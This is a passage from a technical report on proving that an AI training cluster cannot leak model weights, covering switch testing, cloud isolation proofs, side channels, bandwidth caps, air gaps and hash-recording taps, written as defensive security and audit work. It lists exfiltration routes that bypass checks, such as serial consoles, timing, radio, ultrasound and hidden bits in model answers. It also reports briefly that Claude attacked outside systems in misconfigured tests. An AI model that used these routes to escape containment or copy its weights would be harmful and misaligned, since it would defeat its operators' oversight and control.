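4. It reports any difference, and an engineer works out whether the switch or the model is wrong.

For r₂, the condition in step 2 is "r₂ and not r₁". A solver might answer with a UDP packet from 10.20.4.17 to port 53. The switch should drop this packet, but it would also drop it if r₂ were missing, because no other rule permits it. The test would pass without showing that r₂ works. For an isolation test, the condition should be

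r₂ and r₃ and (not r₁)

so that the packet would get out if r₂ failed. These are the packets that SecGuru would list if it compared the ACL with and without r₂. The tester also needs a second packet that should arrive by the same route, since a dropped packet might only mean that a cable is unplugged.

Another part of the tool sends the switch a long series of requests to add, change or delete entries, some of them deliberately invalid. Together, the two parts found 154 bugs in PINS and in Cerberus, a stack that an outside vendor was developing.

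| Where the bug was | PINS | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|
| Switch software | 104 | 24 |
| Hardware | 1 | 1 |
| The P4 model | 15 | 3 |
| Simulator and other tools | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **122** | **32** |

Software caused by far the most faults. A third of the PINS bugs arose because two components interpreted the agreement between them differently. The hardware fault in Cerberus, electrical interference that made a port drop packets, would not cause a leak.

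The team changed the chip in PINS partway through, and bugs returned in components that had already passed. The new chip had a built-in rule that sent packets near their hop limit to the switch's processor, even when the controller had ordered otherwise. A passing result therefore applies only to the tested combination of chip and software, and the operator has to repeat the tests after replacing or updating either.

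Google has kept using the method. *P4 Based Automated Reasoning for the Networking Masses* (P4 Workshop, 2024) reports that, across every type of data-centre switch role deployed since 2020, the method found more than 200 bugs and fewer than five escaped. This is a good record for reliability but weaker evidence for isolation, because an escaped bug is counted only if somebody later notices it.

### Why passing is weaker than proof

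*Automated Switch Validation with Path-Complete Testing at Scale* (Nagy and Kheradmand, 2025) reports that the total number of bugs found had passed 300 by October 2025. One of them affected only IPv6 packets that matched an ACL entry. The tool was generating one packet per entry, so the engineers found the bug only because the solver happened to choose IPv6.

They responded by testing every path through the model, where a path is a combination of entries that one packet can match. Two tables with 3,000 and 2,000 entries have six million combinations, though most are impossible. For one switch with about 800 entries, the tool took eight hours to generate two million packets, and running them would have taken more than two days. Merging similar entries reduced this to 20,000 packets and seven minutes. This assumes that similar entries "probably trigger the same bugs". Early runs had already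 revealed a possible new bug involving an optional IPv6 header inside another packet.

Even a test of every path can miss a fault, because it usually sends only one packet per path, and a faulty switch may handle two packets differently where the model treats them alike. Suppose a memory fault makes the chip check the 24th bit of the source address when it applies r₂, although the rule should ignore that bit. The rule then matches only addresses whose third number is even. The switch drops the test packet from 10.20.4.17, but a packet from 10.20.5.17 falls through to r₃ and leaves the cluster. The test passes even though half of the 4,096 training addresses can send packets out of the cluster.

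Random packets would soon expose this fault. If a fault affects a fraction p of packets, the chance that n random packets all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 1/2, ten packets all miss the fault about once in a thousand tries. If the fault affected only one training address and one source port, p would be about 1 in 268 million, and a tester would need about 800 million packets for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker who plants a fault can make its trigger even rarer. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a literature review, lists two related problems as open: checking the integrity of the programs and table entries loaded into switches, and verifying a network when an attacker controls one of its programmable devices.

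Some faults don't appear in any test of the current system. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (Wang, Pan and Appel, 2024) describes a P4 program whose author forgot to set a field's initial value. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the switch, happened to set the field to zero, so the program worked. The language allows a compiler to leave any value there, so a later version of the compiler could have broken the program without any change to its code. Wang, Pan and Appel found the error while trying to prove that the program worked for every input and every permitted compiler behaviour.

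The proof also covers parts of the switch that most verification tools leave out, such as the engine that copies packets. One of the verified programs sends header fields from every 1,024th packet to a monitoring channel. This is intentional, but it gives the data a second destination that a model built only from forwarding tables would miss. An isolation model should therefore list every copying function that is switched on.

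Compilers also have bugs. *Gauntlet* (2020) describes a tool that generates P4 programs and uses a solver to check that each step of compilation preserves their meaning. In eight months it found 96 bugs, 34 of which changed a program's behaviour without causing a crash. *P4-SpecTec* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, August 2026) reported 24 more in the official P4 specification and its reference compiler. The specification is 190 pages of informal prose, so two careful engineers can read it differently. Lee and colleagues wrote an executable version, and the group that maintains the language has conditionally adopted their tools. Their version leaves out undefined values, though, so it would not settle what happens to the forgotten field.

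A network can also fail even when each program works correctly on its own. *Argo* (2025) reports 10 bugs that occur only when programs on different switches or servers interact. For a small cluster with identical switches, a reasonable plan is to test one switch thoroughly in a laboratory and then regularly test the live network with packets designed to escape the cluster.

### What enforces the rules at the server

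In a cloud, the last filter before a packet leaves a server belongs to the provider. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes servers in which separate small computers, called Nitro Cards, handle all communication with the outside. One of these cards enforces security groups. A program that takes over the training server's operating system can't change the card's rules, though it could change those of a firewall inside the server. But a "no path" result from Amazon's tools relies on the card's code applying those rules correctly.

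AWS has announced a large proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps the virtual machines on each of these servers apart. The proof does not cover network filtering. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS moved the job of isolating virtual machines out of its hypervisor into a component small enough to verify. The hypervisor still selects which machines to run, but it must request any operation that touches a virtual machine's data from the engine. The engine also controls the tables that translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into physical ones (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

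AWS's engineers wrote a mathematical description of the engine's code and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, to establish four kinds of property:

- Each verified operation does what its specification requires.
- The code has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
- It never stops because of a runtime error.
- No virtual machine's private data leaks to another party or changes without authorization.

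To define leakage, the engineers compare two possible states of the server. Write s ~ t if an observer, such as a neighbouring virtual machine, can't tell state s from state t. The engine preserves confidentiality if

s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t)

for every step that the proof covers. Suppose s and t differ only in the weights stored in the training server's memory. After the engine has handled a request, the neighbour still can't tell which weights are there. The proof allows for exceptions in the form of permitted flows of information out of a virtual machine.

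This proof doesn't cover the packets that the training server sends. According to AWS, customer data moves directly between the virtual machine and the input and output devices that the Nitro Cards provide. A faulty card could therefore let a forbidden packet out even if the isolation engine works correctly.

The proof also covers only part of the engine. In a December 2025 announcement, Mulligan described the engine as correct "for all operations", but AWS's later statements are narrower. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in a 2026 conference abstract, say that the proof covers the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. The management of PCI devices is still to be added, which matters for a training server because GPUs and network cards are PCI devices. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, states that the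 proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the proofs. He adds that the engine is available on all servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The first Graviton5 servers are general-purpose machines, so a developer that rents GPU servers should ask whether theirs have the engine.

AWS has proved a narrower result about the cards, that the code that reads control messages from the network has no memory errors, whatever the message contains. This rules out one way to take over a card, but it doesn't show that the card applies a security group correctly. Customers can test that by sending packets the group should block to another machine they control. They would be testing AWS's code without seeing it, and the test would have the same limits as any other.

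Verification tools usually model a shared service such as a NAT gateway as one device, but *Aragog*, by Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, describes Azure's gateway as a program of over 40,000 lines spread across many servers. The system keeps several copies of each connection's record. Microsoft chose speed over keeping the copies in constant agreement, so after a failure a server may use an out-of-date copy until the system corrects it. Yaseen and colleagues check the running system against rules such as "at most one server is in charge of a connection". They found at least four bugs, each within about a tenth of a second of it occurring. Such monitoring detects a fault only after it happens, when some packets have already gone to the wrong place.

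### Bringing in the management network

Operators often analyse the network that carries training data and leave the management network out of the snapshot. But the two networks meet in every server and switch. A server can usually exchange commands with its baseboard management controller over an internal connection. A switch's processor receives some packets from the data ports and also has a port on the management network. In PINS, a program on that processor accidentally sent some outgoing packets back to the central controller. A model that connects only the data ports does not include that path.

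Suppose the training server at 10.20.4.17 has a management controller at 10.40.4.17. Administrators connect to the controllers from a machine at 10.40.250.5, which can also reach the office network and, through it, the internet. No packet from 10.20.4.17 can reach the internet, so an analysis of the training network correctly finds no path. Data can still go from the server to its controller, then to the administrators' machine, and from there through the office network to the internet.

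To include these routes, the operator can extend the model in four ways:

1. Add every management controller, switch processor, serial console server, and power or cooling controller as a node.
2. Connect each server to its own controller, and each switch's data ports to its processor, in both directions.
3. Load the settings of the management switches and firewalls into the same snapshot as those of the training network.
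4. Treat all the new nodes as relays when calculating the closure C, and treat connections to vendors' support or update services as exits.

Step 2 requires checking the hardware settings. On many servers the management controller can share the server's ordinary network port, and some controllers move to that port automatically when the dedicated port has no cable. The controller then has an address on a network where the operator doesn't expect it.

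In the example, C now includes the administrators' machine, and the check fails. Allowing only this machine to open connections to the controllers doesn't solve the problem, because the controllers' replies can carry data. The operator has to remove the machine's route to the office, or trust the machine explicitly and record why.

These small computers could realistically relay data. *Octopus* (2026) gives the example of Ripple20, a set of flaws in the networking code of many embedded systems that could, among other things, let an attacker run programs on the device. Firmware updates are also a risk, because they can change how a switch or controller handles packets without changing its configuration. AWS accepts only cryptographically signed updates for its cards, which stops outsiders from supplying firmware but doesn't prevent mistakes in firmware the vendor has signed.

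AWS's own management network uses a *Passive communications design* that other operators could copy. The management components on a server never open an outbound connection. They wait for commands, and the central system fetches logs and measurements from them. Any attempt to connect outwards indicates a bug or an intrusion and raises an alarm. A tool can easily check the corresponding filter, because the allowlist for new outbound connections is empty. The machines that collect the replies still belong in C.

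AWS customers can manage a virtual machine through its serial console, a text connection that works even when the machine's network doesn't. A program on an isolated training server could write a secret to the console, and someone with the right account permissions could read it from outside. The data never passes through a security group or a route table, so a network analysis doesn't include it. At 115,200 bits a second, a common speed for serial connections, sending a thousand characters takes less than a tenth of a second. An auditor should therefore review the account's permissions for console access as well as the network analysis.

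The customer can't inspect the rest of AWS's management network, but the security company NCC Group has reviewed several of AWS's claims about it. According to AWS, these include the claim that every use of an administrative interface requires authorization and leaves a log entry.

### Cables, radios and timing

The isolation contract for switches, described earlier, requires every next hop to be inside the cluster. But a forwarding table identifies only a port, so checking the contract depends on the operator's records of where each port's cable goes. For example, the table on spine S1 might send traffic to port 17, which the records list as the link to leaf L2. If a technician has plugged the cable into border router B instead, traffic leaves the cluster even though every formula in the contract is still true according to the records.

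Such mistakes are likely where people work on the cabling every day. Mogul and Wilkes (2023), in *Physical Deployability Matters*, quote a Google colleague who called large data centres "active construction sites". Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because removal might damage something nearby. The company uses software to plan each connection and then check that everything is in place.

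Switches can help with that check, because most can send their name and port number to the device at the other end of a cable. A program can compare these messages with the plan and report any difference. It should also report active ports with no recorded neighbour, since a hidden device may not send any messages. Mogul and Wilkes warn that a malicious insider could add an extra network card or attach equipment that reads an unencrypted link. They recommend continuous auditing of hardware and firmware. The audit must include the inside of servers, because a card that connects a server to a mobile phone network would bypass every switch.

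Data can also travel without a network device at either end. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects measured speeds for such channels:

| Channel | Measured speed |
|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips, through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100,000 bits a second |
| Changes in a processor's power use, read from the power line | 1,000 bits a second |
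| Ultrasound through air, over 6 m | 180,000 bits a second |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 million bits a second |

Software alone can produce the signals in the upper two rows, so malware or a model on an isolated server might produce them, but somebody would still have to place a receiver nearby. The ultrasound channels also need special transmitters. In MIRI's scenario, the suspect owns the data centre and can hide equipment in it, which is a much harder case than an operator trying to protect its own cluster.

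MIRI argues for limiting the total rate of such leaks to a few thousand bits a second, because ruling them out would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take over three years to leak. The limit gives almost no protection to a secret of a couple of lines, which would leak in less than a second.

Permitted connections can also leak data through their timing. Suppose the policy lets a server send one fixed message an hour to an outside monitor. A program on the server can convey almost 12 bits an hour by choosing the second at which to send the message, since log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8. At that rate, it can send 200 characters in less than six days. A reachability check would still correctly report that the message is on the allowlist. Similarly, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the confidentiality proof for this verified operating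 system kernel holds only for channels visible in the model and doesn't cover timing. AWS reduces one timing risk between customers by giving each virtual machine its own processor cores and memory.

A verification tool can support an auditor's claim that no packet leaves over the listed links. Because of these channels, it cannot support the claim that no information leaves the building.

### The assumptions in order

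| Layer | What a proof about the configuration assumes | How the assumption fails | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch software | It installs every entry as written | It loses or alters an entry | Read the tables back from the chip; send test packets generated from a model |
| Switch tables | Every entry fits | A deny rule goes missing | Compare the number of entries with guaranteed sizes; write filters without deny rules |
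| Switch chip and compiler | Packets follow the tables and the program | A memory fault, a built-in exception or a wrong translation | Test packets, repeated after every update; proofs for some programmable switches |
| Hypervisor | It keeps virtual machines apart | One machine can read another's memory | AWS's proof, for part of the engine on Graviton5 servers |
| Cloud network card | It applies security groups correctly | Faulty code lets a packet through | The customer's own test packets; evidence from the provider |
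| NAT gateways and firewalls | Each acts as one consistent device | Copies of a connection's record disagree | Monitoring of the running service |
| Management network | It offers no way out | A controller, console or switch processor relays data | The same reachability tool, run on a combined snapshot; a review of console permissions |
| Cables and added devices | They match the records | A swapped cable or a hidden card | Neighbour announcements, port inventories and physical inspection |
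| Radio, sound, power and timing | Data leaves only as packets on listed links | A program signals by other means | None from reachability tools; physical measures can limit the rate |

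## Physical limits on what can leave: bandwidth caps, taps and air gaps

A path that a reachability check misses might carry a few bits a second or 100 gigabits a second. A bandwidth cap limits how many bits a link can carry each second, so it bounds what can leave over that link, whatever the routes and filters allow. It does not prove that no path exists. An operator can also record everything that crosses a link (a tap) or remove the link (an air gap).

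### How long a terabyte takes

Stealing a model's weights over a capped link takes at least M / (c × r) seconds, where M is the size of the weights in bits (one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits), c is the factor by which the thief compresses them, and r is the cap in bits per second.

| Cap | 1 TB of weights | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | Secret of 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Under a millisecond |
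| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8.3 minutes | 80 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 5 kilobits a second | 51 years | 3.2 years | 6 months | 0.3 seconds |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. Its experiments restored working models only up to 7 billion parameters, so the figures for a frontier model are uncertain. Still, a bandwidth cap that ignores compression could be a hundred times too high. If an operator wants the theft of 1 TB of weights to take at least a year, and allows for hundredfold compression, all outgoing links combined can carry only about 2,500 bits a second.

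A long transfer gives the operator more time to notice it. If the operator has a chance p of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days escapes notice with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 10% and a cap of 10 megabits a second, the thief has a 38% chance of escaping notice while copying the full terabyte, and a 94% chance if the copy is compressed 16 times. At 1 megabit a second, the thief's chance falls to about 1 in 17,000 for the full terabyte.

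None of these caps protects a secret that is only a couple of lines long. They also do little to stop a model from attacking outside systems, because an attack can take far less traffic than copying the weights. Claude attacked outside systems in the misconfigured tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026.

The cap should be in hardware, because an attacker who takes over a switch can raise a rate limit set in its configuration.

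### Caps on a working company

Anthropic introduced egress caps in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, its set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It called the caps "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new security measures. The caps slow the theft of model weights, and the company's security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. In 2025 it had evidently not reached that point, and it gave no figure for the caps. ASL-3 does not aim to stop state-backed groups that specifically target the company.

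The main obstacle to a low upload cap is the volume of data sent to customers. Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, and predicted that a laboratory's most powerful model would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over its lifetime than its own size. But *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* puts OpenAI's text output at about 1 TB a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a cap that lets all the text through would also let a thief copy the weights out in about a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower cap.

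Another approach is to check that the answers are what the model would have produced. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* reports that such checks can limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic to users. If that traffic is 1 TB a day, an attacker could hide at most 5 GB a day in it. Stealing 1 TB of weights would then take 200 days, or two days with hundredfold compression.

A training cluster has no customers, so its cap can be much lower. If 1,000 researchers each need 1 MB of logs and results a day, an average of 93 kilobits a second is enough. At that rate, 1 TB of weights would take 1,000 days to leave, but only ten if compressed a hundredfold.

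### Air gaps and weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues combine a bandwidth cap with an air gap in version 0.1 of their SL5 standard, published in March 2026. It describes two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It may cover several sites, and traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

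The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models' weights, such as those for training and inference. All code must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments that do not need the weights run in the outer zone.

The standard calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but code still has to get in and results have to get out. Hardware therefore caps the outbound rate at a level meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected", a stricter aim than Anthropic's, which relies on detection. A thief would have to get the weights through the cap and then out of a network with no external connection. But the thief could spend months collecting them on a machine in the outer zone, so the operator should count the time from the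 first byte that leaves the enclave.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave. Otherwise, the standard requires other controls. It suggests several ways to reduce the outbound data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out a plan for an experiment that a less capable model then carries out.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Any transfer too large for the bandwidth cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. One 28 TB drive a day carries an average of 2.6 gigabits a second, and reachability tools do not model these drives, so an auditor should examine the drive records as carefully as the network.

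Data also has to come in from outside. The standard requires it to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. A two-way link from the staging area could also carry data out. One-way inbound hardware would prevent this, but an ordinary TCP connection needs replies, so the operator would need different software for the transfer.

Version 0.1 gives no number for the cap and leaves the bandwidth thresholds as an open question, to be settled according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. For now, an auditor can only ask the operator to justify its own value of r, including the compression factor it assumed.

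The usual objection to air gaps is that they slow research. According to the standard, training spread over several sites may become infeasible, and the only alternative it describes is a speculative one in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said in May 2026 that the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October the company had built a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security, mainly to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It tested the workloads without matching physical security and did not publish the productivity result, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much air gaps would slow research.

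### Hashing everything that crosses a link

If a link has to stay, a tap can record what crosses it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap designed for international agreements between parties that do not trust each other. The auditor wants evidence that a data centre did only the work its operator declared, but the operator wants to keep its data private. The auditor therefore receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash.

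The device sits between the servers and the point where encryption to the outside world ends. When a model's answer leaves for a customer, the process is as follows:

1. The device overwrites header fields that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because a program could hide data in them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.
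3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the auditor over a separate optical fibre.
4. The operator stores the contents and notes which inputs and outputs belong to each hash.
5. Later, the auditor picks a hash and challenges the operator to account for it.
6. The operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a verification facility, which reruns the model and checks that it gets the same hash. The auditor learns the result but does not see the data.

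Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts to account for that hash.

Some of the values in step 1 have to be random, because an outsider who can predict them could hijack a connection. But whoever chose them could use them to send a message. The operator and the auditor therefore each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is random if at least one of them chose randomly. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The operator can use them to confirm that the auditor receives only hashes.

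If a fraction f of the hashes has no honest explanation, n random challenges will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1%, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of finding one. A secret in a single packet would almost certainly go undetected, since a large cluster could send 200 million packets a second. An operator worried about thieves could also compare every hash with its own records, which does not require rerunning the model. Both checks happen after the data has left.

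The design assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic through the device and that the operator keeps everything the device hashes. It also assumes that most of the traffic is model answers to customers. A training cluster sends out other data, such as GPU temperatures, which no facility can recompute. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the agreement's rules to limit how much of this data may leave.

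One estimate of the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs assumes a deliberately bad case, where every token travels in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, though this does not include the servers to run them. The auditor would need another 200 petabytes if every packet had its own hash. Hashing packets in groups reduces this. It also protects the operator's privacy, because an auditor could identify a token that was hashed on its own by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens and looking for a match.

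Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They have simulated the design but not yet tested it in hardware.

### What can still get past a tap

Steps 1 and 2 do not remove every way of hiding data in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate what remains:

| Where the data hides | Estimated capacity | Countermeasure |
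|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second on a 100-gigabit link | Send a fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Send connections in a fixed order |
| Wording of the model's answers | Up to 40 megabits a second for 200,000 GPUs | Make the model's output exactly repeatable |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,200 bits a day | Investigate unusual failure rates |

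Once the order of packets is fixed, the wording of answers is by far the largest remaining channel for leaking data. Models choose each token partly at random, and a verification facility can repeat the same random choices, but tiny rounding differences between runs still leave a dishonest operator about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to carry 1 TB in 2.3 days, or in 33 minutes if the data is compressed a hundredfold. These figures are for a cluster running at full capacity with the attacker controlling every answer.

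The leak shrinks towards zero if the model always gives exactly the same output for the same input. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that does this for a large production model with little loss of speed. Anthropic has built a related prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

Data can also bypass the tap, for example by radio or through the power line. MIRI argues that enclosures, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections could keep such channels below the few kilobits a second it considers tolerable, for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. This estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tried the whole system. The estimate also ignores compression. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut the three-year leak in MIRI's example to 13 days.

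MIRI also argues that an operator bound by a treaty loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once, so it has to evade every layer of defence each time. This argument is persuasive for treaties but less so for theft, because a thief may not mind being discovered after taking the weights.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for taps at the edge of the data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that these would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the facility, while taps on the traffic between machines inside would add about 0.2–1.5%. The inside links carry far more data and tolerate less delay. Many of the shortest ones are copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Tapping them would require help from chip makers and at least a year of preparation. An auditor who only wants to know what leaves the building can start with taps at the edge.

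### Caps between servers

Interconnect limits cap the bandwidth between servers inside the cluster to control what the chips can be used for. Training a large model requires servers to exchange huge amounts of data at every step, while servers that answer users' questions (inference) can work almost independently. A low cap should therefore allow inference but make large training runs impractical.

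*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured network traffic between two servers with two GPUs each. Training runs averaged 2–3 GB a second. Text inference used about 10 kB a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kB a second. The paper proposes a limit of 1 MB a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange updates only occasionally. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150–200 MB a second, which their monitor detected. If the limit were a hard cap, the 100 GB would take roughly a day to cross, so the cap would slow a small training run like this one but not prevent it. They acknowledge that better methods might get under the limit. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which involves a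 lot of inference and may need much less traffic between servers.

The monitor is cheap and does not read the contents of the traffic. But it is easy to deceive because it runs as software on the operator's own machines, and it samples traffic only every 15 seconds. A hardware limiter would fix both problems.

A cluster with interconnect limits still needs an egress cap. One terabyte can cross a 1 MB-a-second link in 11.6 days, and a training cluster cannot serve its purpose under such a limit. Loading a new model onto an inference cluster exceeds the limit, so the operator needs an exception. That exception should apply only to inbound data, since an outbound one would let the weights leave at full speed.

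### Checking that every path crosses the limit

A cap or tap covers only the links it is on. Reachability analysis can show whether data can bypass those links. The operator deletes every capped link from a copy of the snapshot and recalculates C, the set of machines that might hold the protected data. If no machine in C can reach the exit, every modelled path to the exit crosses at least one capped link. Batfish's waypoint queries check the same thing for individual packets, but the operator still has to add the relays.

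If the caps on the deleted links are r₁ to rₖ, at most

t × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

bits can leave in t seconds, however many relays the data passes through. Suppose a training cluster has three ways out: the package proxy, capped at 10 megabits a second; a telemetry collector, capped at 1 megabit; and a serial console that runs at 115,200 bits a second. Together they can carry 11.1 megabits a second, so 1 TB of weights needs at least 8.3 days.

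If an engineer then connects a spine switch to the border router with an uncapped 100-gigabit link, the weights can leave in 80 seconds, even though the three caps still work. The check on the altered snapshot finds a path and fails. Some network equipment is built to join its two sides directly when it loses power, to keep traffic flowing. If a capping device does this, the model should treat it as an uncapped link so that the check fails.

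The same method works for taps, where a path around the device leaves the record of hashes incomplete. For a cluster built to the SL5 standard, the operator would run one check to confirm that data can leave each enclave only through its capped boundary, and another to confirm that the outer network has no exit.

The caps limit the damage from mistakes that a reachability check cannot detect. The mistyped allowlist described earlier would pass the check and let the proxy send data to strangers, but the cap would limit that traffic to 10 megabits a second. Neither measure covers a cable missing from the records, because the tool does not model it and nobody has capped it, so the operator still needs to compare the ports in use with the inventory.

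## From a tool's answer to evidence an auditor can check

Companies that handle payment cards have to show outside assessors that card data cannot leave their networks by an unapproved route. An AI laboratory would have to show much the same about model weights. In 2019, Backes and colleagues reported that AWS used Tiros to generate part of its evidence that the many AWS services running on its own virtual networks meet PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard.

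### What Tiros contributes to a payment-card audit

The five requirements they list come from the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) and concern the cardholder data environment, the part of a network that stores, processes or transmits card data.

| Requirement | What it covers | What a reachability tool can work out | What a person still has to judge |
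|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Connections between the environment and untrusted networks | Every connection the settings allow | Which connections the business needs |
| 1.3.1 | A buffer network that limits inbound traffic to authorized public services | Which machines outsiders can reach | Which services to authorize |
| 1.3.2 | Inbound internet traffic, which may go only to the buffer network | Whether outsiders can reach any other address | Which machines belong in the buffer network |
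| 1.3.4 | Unauthorized outbound traffic to the internet | Everything that can leave | Which traffic to authorize |
| 1.3.7a | Methods that hide private addresses and routes from the internet | Whether all outbound traffic passes address translation or a proxy | Whether those methods are enough |

Requirement 1.3.4 has the same form as the no-egress invariant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) renumbers it as 1.3.2 and states its objective as "Unauthorized traffic cannot leave the CDE" (cardholder data environment).

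Assessors are supposed to check these requirements by examining firewall and router configurations. Tiros can examine the configurations for them, including combinations of settings that a person would miss, but it cannot interview staff. The second part of Requirement 1.3.7 requires the assessor to ask staff whether each disclosure of private addresses was approved, and Backes and colleagues leave that part off their list. The 2018 standard also requires a documented business reason for every permitted service, and recommends that the person who approves it not be the one who manages the configuration.

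AWS also suggests using Tiros for requirement 11, which covers penetration tests and vulnerability scans. In an AWS (2019) interview, John Backes said that customers could schedule regular Amazon Inspector assessments and use the results as evidence. That is reasonable as a supplement, but a penetration test might find a firewall that fails to enforce its rules, and Tiros cannot because it sends no packets.

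All Things Distributed presented proof as a much higher bar than the "reasonable assurance" that auditors traditionally look for. This is true of the step from a snapshot to a verdict. An outside auditor who receives a "no path" result still has to trust five things:

1. The snapshot is authentic and complete.
2. The model matches the network.
3. The invariant says what everyone meant.
4. The solver gave the right answer.
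5. Nothing relevant changed afterwards.

Mathematics can settle the fourth almost completely. The others need ordinary audit work, although software can help with much of it.

### An authentic and complete snapshot

Tiros reads a customer's settings through AWS's "describe" interfaces, which return lists of resources such as subnets and routes. If a laboratory sends its auditor a saved copy of those lists, the auditor cannot tell whether somebody deleted a route from the copy, because the encrypted connection to AWS protected the lists only in transit and left no signature on the saved file.

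A signed snapshot closes part of this gap:

1. The auditor sends the laboratory a new random number.
2. A collection program reads the settings of every account, switch and firewall, and adds the random number and the time.
3. The program hashes the whole file and signs the hash with a key that the laboratory's staff cannot copy.
4. The auditor checks the signature and runs the verification tool on the file with exactly that hash.

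The signature shows that the program signed this file after the auditor's request and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program received true settings. In a cloud, the auditor can avoid this problem by reading the settings directly from the provider, with read-only credentials and at a time the laboratory does not know in advance.

For switches the laboratory owns, the nearest equivalent is remote attestation, in which a security chip in the switch signs a record of the running software. A switch with altered software cannot produce the expected record. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) warns that if devices collect one another's results, a malicious device can map the network, so each switch should report directly to the auditor's collector.

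A snapshot can be authentic but incomplete. The auditor's tool should treat any link to something missing from the snapshot as an exit, much as the Network Access Analyzer scope did with the transit gateway. This rule cannot detect an account that nothing in the snapshot refers to. To look for such accounts, the auditor can compare the snapshot with the provider's bills and with purchase records for switches and servers.

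Routers may also keep two configurations, the one they are running and the one they will load at the next restart. The 2018 payment-card standard requires the two to match, because engineers often forget to update the second. If an old start-up file still contains a default route, restarting after a power cut could open a path that an earlier check of the running configuration would have missed. The snapshot should include both files, and the tool should check each.

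### Second opinions on the model and the invariant

Apart from the laboratory tests and live comparisons described for Batfish, the most practical safeguard against a wrong model is to run the same snapshot through a second tool. Tiros has something similar built in, because its developers wrote separate translations for Soufflé and MonoSAT. Backes and colleagues compare the two solvers' speed but do not report whether their answers ever differed.

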